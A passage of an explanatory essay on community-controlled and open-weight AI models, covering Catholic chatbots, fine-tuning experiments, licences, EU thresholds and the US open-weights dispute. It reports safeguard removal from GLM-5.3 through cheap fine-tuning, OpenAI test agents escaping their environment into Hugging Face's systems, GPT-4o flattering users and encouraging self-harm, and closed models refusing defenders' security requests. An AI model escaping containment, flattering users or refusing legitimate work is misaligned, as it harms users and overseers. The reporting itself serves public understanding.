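BibleAI's makers wanted it to refuse certain requests. If a user asks for help with a résumé, for example, it is supposed to steer them back to religion. Rhema says that "the refusal part matters more than the answer part", because the worst thing such a model can do is invent a verse. The team trained its model to quote Scripture from an explicit reference instead of from memory, to leave out the Greek or Hebrew when it isn't sure, and to admit when it doesn't know. A group that weakened these refusals would probably get more invented verses, just as the small models in Kazei's experiments invented more answers to factual questions when their refusals were weakened.

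The first rule in BibleAI's default system prompt also limits the model to questions about the Bible, theology, church history and faith, so the redirection may come from the prompt, the weights or both. Deleting the rule and asking for a résumé again would help show which.

Truthly, a Catholic chatbot, has a similar limit. According to Commonweal, it answers questions outside its field by saying that its function is limited to information in line with Catholic teaching and values.

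A parish may not mind that its model won't write résumés, but restricting the model to theology does more harm when a question is partly religious and partly practical. In the dilemma about the dying father, an answer that only says the Church forbids euthanasia and refers the user to a priest can score no higher than 0 under the judges' guidance. The guidance also requires practical help, including palliative care, which a model restricted to theology might decline to discuss.

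A group that wants to set its own limits should probably start from an ordinary chat model, because most of the helpful-only models described earlier did not refuse when instructed to.

### An imitation of Aquinas, and a failure worth publishing

Individuals can do this kind of training at home. Pablo Leyva used an Apple computer with 48 GB of memory to teach a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights to write like the theologians Thomas Aquinas and Augustine. According to *scholastic-llm SFT-v2 @ iter 800* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 377 questions and answers based on passages from the two theologians and the Catechism, and LoRA training changed the equivalent of 0.034% of the model's weights.

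Leyva then tried to improve the result with preference training, but *scholastic-llm DPO-v3* (2026) reports that this failed. The table shows scores for answers to ten new questions, with a maximum of 30 in each row. A program awarded the points by looking for typical words and patterns.

| What the program looked for | Original model | After 377 examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
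| Aquinas's style | 3 | 15 | 16 |
| Augustine's voice | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| Citations of the Catechism | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Structure | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 64 | 64 |

An earlier version trained on only 83 examples had scored 68, so the style didn't take much material to learn. Leyva warns that the model confidently cites Catechism paragraphs by number, but many of those paragraphs don't contain what it attributes to them. The scoring program gave points for these citations anyway, so the rise from 0 to 18 shows that the model learned to cite the Catechism but is little evidence that it learned the contents. A parish would make the same mistake if it judged such a model by how Catholic it sounded.

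Preference training failed because of how Leyva had set it up. The DPO formula given earlier can be shortened to

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

where *m* is the margin by which the model favours the better answer over the worse one, compared with a reference model. The reference is normally the model as it stands when this stage begins, so *m* starts at 0 and the loss at about 0.69. Leyva used the original Qwen model as the reference, the fine-tuned model's own answers as the better ones, and the original model's answers as the worse ones. The fine-tuned model already favoured its own answers so strongly that *m* was 35.4. The loss was then about e<sup>−35.4</sup>, or 0.0000000000000004, which left nothing to learn.

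So the result isn't evidence against preference training in general, or against Rhema's claim about it. It is useful mainly because people who build such models rarely publish their failures. Readers who see only announced models will overestimate how often this kind of training works.

### Magisterium AI: searching instead of training

The best-known Catholic system, Magisterium AI, relies on retrieval. Its maker, Longbeard, builds software for the Catholic Church. In *What is Catholic AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, says the system opened in 2023 with about 600 documents, such as the Catechism and the Code of Canon Law. Users soon asked what the Church would say about their own lives, and these texts didn't give the model enough information to answer well. Longbeard added papal homilies and addresses, in which popes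 apply doctrine to particular situations. Sanders says this "made a huge difference". By the time of the interview, the library held over 28,000 documents.

Longbeard has changed the model behind the system several times. It dropped an early Google model that refused to answer some questions about church teaching, one of the few actual refusals reported in these accounts. It later used Claude and then Gemini. At the time of the interview it was using an open-weight model that Sanders calls "OSS", probably OpenAI's gpt-oss, hosted by Groq. Sanders would switch to a closed model "in a heartbeat" if it did better on Longbeard's benchmarks. Retrieval makes such changes fairly easy because the library stays the same, whereas with fine-tuning each new model would have to be trained on the texts again.

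Sanders also says that Longbeard tried fine-tuning and abandoned it because it "cut it off at the knees". He thinks fine-tuning can give a model the right personality, but says the results didn't hold up on the many unusual questions users ask. He worries about the 1% of answers in which a model says something crazy and someone posts it online.

Sanders gives no scores and doesn't say which texts or methods the company used. Continued pretraining on a small, unmodified archive tends to work poorly, so a team that had tried only that might reach the same conclusion. His account is good evidence of why one company chose retrieval, but weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. The FaithfulWeights experiment suggests that fine-tuning can help, though an average gain doesn't rule out the rare bad answers that Sanders fears.

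Published descriptions can hide the difference between the two methods. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) says Magisterium AI "has been trained on" more than 32,000 Catholic texts. Sanders has also called it "trained directly on the Magisterium", meaning the Church's official teaching, but in the interview he describes a search system that uses a general model.

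Longbeard is training its own model, Ephrem, from scratch because Sanders believes no company's finished model can be fully faithful to the Church. The second version, which had 3 billion weights, was 50% better than the next comparable model on Longbeard's own fidelity benchmark, according to Sanders, but it had trouble with reasoning and languages. Longbeard had to mix in outside data to improve those skills, so even a model trained from scratch learns from texts the Church didn't choose. ThePrint reports that the launch is planned for 2027. Sanders eventually wants people to run Ephrem on their own hardware at home.

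### What Catholic critics object to

Sanders warned the Church about depending on other people's systems, telling Shiner (2026) that "whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say." The interview, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, appeared in Crux, a news site that Longbeard has sponsored for years. His point also applies to his own system. A reviewer for the National Catholic Reporter found Magisterium AI a good start but selective. For instance, the tool implied that Pope Francis's statements against women priests also applied to women deacons, and its answer on sharing communion leaned to the right. The reviewer suspected that its makers look for documents they like and ignore others. An accidental gap in the library could have the same effect, and users can't tell which it is without seeing the list of documents.

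Sanders (2025) defends the project in *In Defense of Catholic AI*, a letter replying to an essay by Lily Abadal. He claims that Magisterium AI is more faithful to church teaching than the average layperson and many clergy, but offers no measurements. His better argument is that without Magisterium AI, most people online would ask a secular chatbot rather than a priest.

FaithfulBench partly supports this. The models served Catholics badly when the prompt didn't mention the user's faith, but did much better when a single line mentioned it. A fair test would therefore compare Magisterium AI with a general chatbot whose user has mentioned being Catholic, which Sanders doesn't do.

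Better content wouldn't satisfy every critic. New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI* grants that the answers may be excellent but objects to the chatbot format. It argues that a chatbot draws people into conversation with something that cannot converse, and that nobody vouches for its answers as a witness to the faith. It quotes the chatbot wishing the writer peace and points out that no one had wished him anything. Sanders replies to such worries that the system is built to send people to their parish, the sacraments and the Catechism. That doesn't answer the objection to conversation, although a search tool that returned passages without greetings or advice would avoid most of it.

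Other Catholics hold views between these two. In *A Response To NCR's "The Rise of the Catholic Anti-AI Movement"*, a reply to a newspaper report, the Jesuit Spitzer (2026) takes seriously the danger of chatbots that imitate sympathy and friendship. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's commission on AI, told Shiner (2026) for *Catholic AI* that it would be wrong to demonise the technology, but that "technologies are never neutral" because their developers leave a mark on them.

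Sanders wants the commission to help create an authoritative Catholic benchmark. Some of the testing could start sooner, because Kadous and colleagues have published their dilemmas and code. Someone could give the same Catholic dilemmas to Magisterium AI, BibleAI, and an unmodified Gemma model given one line about the user's faith. Until someone does, readers can't tell from the builders' accounts whether their years of work produce better advice than adding that line.

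### A language community that controls its recordings

For a small language, the shortage of recordings and text is usually a bigger obstacle than refusals. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori to record themselves reading sentences. It used the recordings to train speech recognition, which turns spoken Māori into text and makes decades of radio archives searchable. It has kept control of the data and released material under its own licence, based on the Māori principle of guardianship.

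This gives Te Hiku Media more control than a group that fine-tunes somebody else's chat model, because Te Hiku Media decides who may use the recordings as well as what to build from them. But the case provides little evidence about refusals or values. A speech recogniser transcribes speech and gives no advice, so the community could judge it by counting wrong words. A chat model in Māori would need far more text, and its makers would face the same questions as the Catholic builders about whose views it expresses.

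### Activists and journalists

Activists who want local models mostly want privacy. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes their case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). Companies can read what users type into a hosted model, governments can demand that text from the companies, and spies can steal it. Hosted models also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people living under authoritarian governments don't have.

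The essay opens with an imaginary dissident who downloads an AI assistant, plans a protest with it overnight and publicizes the protest before dawn. Gladstein also describes real activists whom the foundation has trained and supplied with AI assistants, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia, Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Leopoldo Lopez of Venezuela. He reports that activists have used such assistants to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet is down. These are an advocate's own observations, and he doesn't say that the three ran their models locally.

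He also concedes that local AI is "still in the early stages". Anyone can run a small model on a phone, but he says models that size aren't powerful enough for the personal agents activists need. A laptop can run a larger model, though still one far smaller than those behind the best hosted agents. For now, using a capable agent usually means sending it data over the internet, so activists who need secrecy have to manage with simpler help, such as translating or summarising a document.

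Gladstein goes too far in saying that the dissident can work without fear of a leak. Running the model locally keeps her questions from an AI company, but she has to go online to reach other people, and the police can seize the laptop. An agent with access to her messages could also send them somewhere by mistake, or because someone had tampered with its files.

Her model could still refuse some of her requests. In the audit of political requests described earlier, the two small open-weight models refused nearly half of the requests that involved organising other people. Both models are old, and others may behave differently, but she would need to test hers before the night she needs it.

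Gladstein extends the argument to journalists, who could work on a story without worrying about someone spying on their reporting. He presents this as something they need and doesn't describe a newsroom that has done it. A newsroom could usefully report which model its staff ran, on what computer and for which tasks, and how many errors they found when they checked the model's work against the documents.

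## A copy that nobody can change: release records, licences and law

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights later in 2025. When the paper was written, that model had over 3 million downloads a month. If someone found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected file, but people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

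### What the developer gives up and the holder takes on

Once somebody has downloaded a model, its developer can't repair or retire that copy, add refusals to it, or suspend the person using it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer loses these options permanently. It also counts this as a benefit, because users get a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw.

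The group still has to look after the model, however. Somebody has to keep a backup, since the developer may take the file off the download site, and watch for faults that researchers report. If the developer publishes a better version, the group must download it, repeat any fine-tuning and test the result again. Until then it can only work around the problem, for example with a new system prompt or a filter of its own. If a member uses the model to harass someone, only the group can take away that member's access.

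A downloaded copy also keeps its known weaknesses. When somebody publishes a wording that gets round a model's refusals, a company can adjust its hosted version within days, but the downloaded version remains open to it for as long as anyone uses that copy.

The developer's last chance to fix anything is therefore before release. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but, by its own account, held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Casper and colleagues call this staged deployment, which lets a developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

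### What happened to hosted models in 2025 and 2026

Companies changed or withdrew hosted models for quite different reasons during these two years.

| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reverses an update to GPT-4o | Flattery and encouragement of self-harm |
| August 2025 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying users | Arrival of GPT-5, then protests |
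| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT | Few remaining users |
| June 2026 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 19 days | US government order |
| October 2026 | Anthropic adds an instruction against copying games to Claude Code | Concern about infringement |

Some users had become attached to GPT-4o and its agreeable manner. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day by the time it left ChatGPT for good. With ChatGPT's large user base, that could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement on 29 January and carried it out 15 days later, on 13 February. On 11 March it also removed the three versions of GPT-5.1, a model released four months earlier.

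Developers who pay to use the models in their own software usually get more warning. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the models retired from ChatGPT remained available to developers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that developers got about six months' notice before the image generators DALL·E 2 and 3 were shut down in May 2026. So a group that built its own program on a hosted model would have had time to replace it, while a group that used the ChatGPT page had about two weeks' notice.

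In the June case, the US Department of Commerce cited national security and barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. McCann (2026) explains in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that Anthropic had no reliable way to apply the order selectively, so it had to cut off every customer on 12 June. The models came back on 1 July with new safeguards and changes to access. Fortune (2026) reports that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

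None of this could have happened to a file on a group's own computer. The correction of April 2025 would not have reached that file either, so a group with a local copy of the flattering GPT-4o would have had to discover the fault and replace the model on its own.

The public record also covers retirements much better than smaller changes. The instruction in Claude Code became public because a user posted its wording. Nobody outside the companies can say how many other instructions and filters changed without an announcement, so a count of official notices understates how often hosted models change.

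### The same file can still give different answers

A local model's weights stay the same, but the software that runs them may change. A runtime adds up thousands of numbers for each token and has to round the results, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

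Real computers keep more digits, but a new runtime or a different graphics card may still add numbers in a different order. This usually doesn't change the output, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one ranks higher, and all the text that follows may differ. If one of those tokens begins a refusal and the other begins an answer, the same weights may produce a refusal on one computer and an answer on another.

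Updates to the runtime can have larger effects. A new version may change the chat template or default settings, or cut off long documents earlier. A group that needs stable behaviour should therefore store the runtime's installer, the template and the settings with the weights, and run its saved test questions after any update. Never updating is also risky, because the runtime may have security flaws.

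The model's information also becomes outdated. Training data for Llama-3.1-8B ends in December 2023, so an unaided copy will still name Francis as pope, although Leo XIV succeeded him in May 2025. Other outdated information, such as a medicine's safety warnings or a crisis line's number, is more dangerous. Retrieval can supply newer documents, and the system prompt can state today's date. But somebody has to keep the document collection up to date, and the model will often still answer from its training data with no sign of doubt.

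### Apache 2.0 and a licence with a use policy

After release, a developer can control a model only through its licence, and some developers give up most of that control. Alibaba published its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a general software licence from 2004. The licence grants rights that are "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable", and it has no list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Under the termination clause, anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent rights the licence gave them.

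Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* (2024) allows most of the same things, including fine-tuning and commercial use, but with conditions. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and anyone who publishes a model made from Llama must start its name with "Llama". Every user must also follow an acceptable use policy, whose prohibited uses include "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and "the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", with law and medicine as examples.

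Under the Llama licence, Meta "may terminate this Agreement if you are in breach", and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 can put its next model under stricter terms, but it can't withdraw the licence from people who already have the old model and keep to the licence's conditions. For this reason alone, a group that wants to use a model for decades has good reason to prefer Apache 2.0.

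Suppose a tenants' association uses a local Llama model to write legal advice for its members. Meta doesn't receive the questions or answers, and nothing in the weights checks whether the licence is still valid, so the model would run as before if Meta terminated the agreement. Meta could act only after learning of the breach some other way, perhaps from a public website or a dissatisfied member, and would then have to rely on letters and courts. The association may also be breaking its country's rules on who can give legal advice, which apply whichever model it uses.

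Enforcement is easier when somebody publishes an altered model. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that compare two sets of weights to determine whether they were trained independently, which could help a company prove that a model is based on its own. Developers can also build hidden marks into the weights, though users can easily switch off marks that depend on the software that chooses the tokens. Hugging Face can remove models from its site, but it has trouble finding all the ones that break its rules.

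Whether copyright protects weights at all is also disputed, since a computer calculates them during training. If copyright doesn't protect them, a developer may have to rely on the licence as a contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it. A use policy therefore mainly restrains identifiable organisations with a reputation to protect, such as dioceses and newspapers, and does little to stop an anonymous attacker.

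### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it, to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A small organisation might worry that it takes on these duties if it fine-tunes someone else's model and publishes the result.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a high threshold for this. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate for training is

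$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

A third of this is 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Now suppose a parish writes 2,000 questions and answers of 500 tokens each, 1 million tokens in all, and a LoRA run goes through them three times:

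$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{6}) = 1.44 \times 10^{17}$$

The threshold is about 1.7 million times that figure. The true figure would be even lower, because LoRA skips some of the calculations in the estimate. Training once on the 150-million-token archive from the earlier example would use 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the group could repeat it about 33,000 times before reaching the threshold.

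If nobody knows how much computing the original took, the guidelines normally set a fallback threshold of a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The fallback is 100 times higher for original models in the Act's highest risk class. The parish's run is far below both. A company that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own modification, including the new training data.

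The guidelines show how the Commission reads the Act, but only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation. A group that stays below the threshold is still subject to the Act's other rules. If it offers a chatbot to the public, people must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI. Uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, carry heavier requirements however little training the group did.

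### The public-safety objection

For people who worry about misuse, the problem is that a copy nobody else can change protects an attacker from interference just as it protects a community. Casper and colleagues note that filters can be useful alongside an open-weight model, but that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, says in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that users who host the model themselves can get round its trained refusals, however strong those refusals are in a test. If a release turns out to have been a mistake, nobody can recall the copies.

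The clearest example of harm comes from image generators. Altered open-weight versions have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. For language models, the main worry in 2026 has been hacking.

In April 2026, Anthropic released its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come close to it. According to Vonk's summary of the results, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The difference is too small to show which model is better.

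In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The techniques that the researchers could also try on Claude models with their safeguards in place failed. After Anthropic altered a copy of GLM-5.3, the copy refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% before, and did no worse on science questions. The computing cost about $4,400. Other people had put altered versions online within days of the release.

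Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so it has an interest in this conclusion. CAISI, which sells no models, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. Its scores on one benchmark, ExploitBench, vary widely. Anthropic counts only complete attacks and reports 12%. CAISI reports 61.1% because it takes the best of three attempts and gives points for partial success. Z.ai reports 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. The three scores for GLM-5.3 can't be compared with each other, but in all three evaluations it is a strong hacking tool, though not the strongest.

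It is harder to establish whether the release has done much damage. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be overstated, because American and British testers found in July that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. But Kimi K3 is an older model, and Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 weaken the argument.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos in April. A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but concedes that "fine" understates the expense and hard work ahead. He notes that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack. The number of disclosed flaws isn't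 enough to show whether he was right, because it includes those that defenders find and repair.

Most communities don't use models like GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware. The objection is much weaker for a model that runs on a laptop and transcribes interviews or answers questions about parish history. Vonk, who recommends local models, similarly thinks the argument that a private copy is nobody else's business works only while the model can't do much.

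### Privacy, research and concentrated power

A doctor, lawyer or human rights worker may not be allowed to send a client's file to an outside company, however well that company protects it. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, lists the analysis of sensitive data and regulated work among the legitimate uses of open models. The safety objection mostly doesn't apply to this kind of work, because a model can summarise a medical record without being good at hacking.

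Defenders also need models that will discuss attacks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2. The writer's team later had the same experience when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers.

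Researchers would lose a lot without open weights. Nearly all the measurements of hidden states described earlier depended on them, and AISI says some of its own safety research did too. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time.

The broadest argument for open models is that they help prevent power from becoming concentrated. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), considers this the clearest case for them. She also helped write the risk-management paper with Casper, so concern about concentrated power is compatible with concern about the risks of open models. The suspension in June gives her argument some support, because one government order cut off every Fable user in the world, while people with their own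 copy of another model could keep using it.

But a group that rents computers to run one of the strongest open-weight models still depends on a company that can refuse it as a customer.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves the information a model has learned in place, so removing the refusals exposes it. Some developers therefore filter the training data so that it contains little about dangerous subjects. Changing the refusals in a local copy then exposes little dangerous information.

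A review by Casper and colleagues found that methods for making a finished model resist harmful fine-tuning have lasted only several hundred training steps in tests by outsiders, even when their inventors reported thousands or tens of thousands. Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such material. The filtering caused no measured loss of ability on unrelated subjects and took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

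However, a filtered model can still use information from its prompt. When the researchers gave theirs a relevant textbook or scientific paper, it answered questions about biological threats well. Retrieval, which lets a community add its history, could therefore also let an attacker add what the filter removed. Nobody has properly tested whether a filtered model given this material is as useful for a complex task as one that learned the subject in training.

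Filtering also doesn't work for everything. It seems most durable when it removes a whole scientific field, and less so when it targets narrow topics or tendencies such as toxic language. It didn't work in a separate test on gpt-oss, so the details of the method probably matter. Filtering is especially difficult for hacking, because defenders need much of the same information as attackers.

Even resistance to thousands of steps may be a low barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack can take minutes and cost tens of dollars if the attacker has suitable texts, though it isn't clear how hard those are to get. Filters also make mistakes, and the one by O'Brien and colleagues removed many harmless documents. A veterinary charity might find that a model trained on the filtered data knows oddly little about animal diseases. The model might answer the charity's questions wrongly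 instead of refusing them, and removing refusals wouldn't help with that.

### The American dispute over open weights

These arguments became a political fight when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower cost. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary also threatened sanctions. A year earlier, officials had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to a trade blacklist called the Entity List. That would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

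On 24 July, companies led by Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The letter was signed by 25 companies at first, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*, and later by 77 organisations, according to PPC Land. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI signed. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as sharing Anthropic's wish for more scrutiny. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

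Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would do little for safety, since the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate businesses. He instead proposed keeping powerful chips from China, stopping the large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

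Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that stricter scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei's testing proposal partly addresses this concern by exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. But he doesn't say in the post what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If its developer couldn't make it safe enough to pass, a testing requirement could effectively ban it. Amodei also concedes that the tests would work only if China took part.

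By mid-November 2026, the United States had no general ban on downloading or using open-weight models. In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt even from the government's voluntary safety reviews. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

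Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of 15 October, the government had not put any of the Chinese developers on the Entity List over the copying allegations. Zhou does list bans on government purchases among the narrower restrictions. On 4 November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. A ban might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech.

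The government did tighten its rules on chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales to data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. This fits Khawam's argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work, but only at the right points, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. The chip rule could delay the next Chinese models, but it does not affect those already on people's computers.

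A future ban wouldn't delete those copies either, but it could make it illegal for an American newsroom or church to keep using one. It could also bar hosting companies from offering the model and download sites from distributing corrections. A group that depends on a Chinese model should therefore keep its texts, training examples and test questions in ordinary files that it can use with another model.
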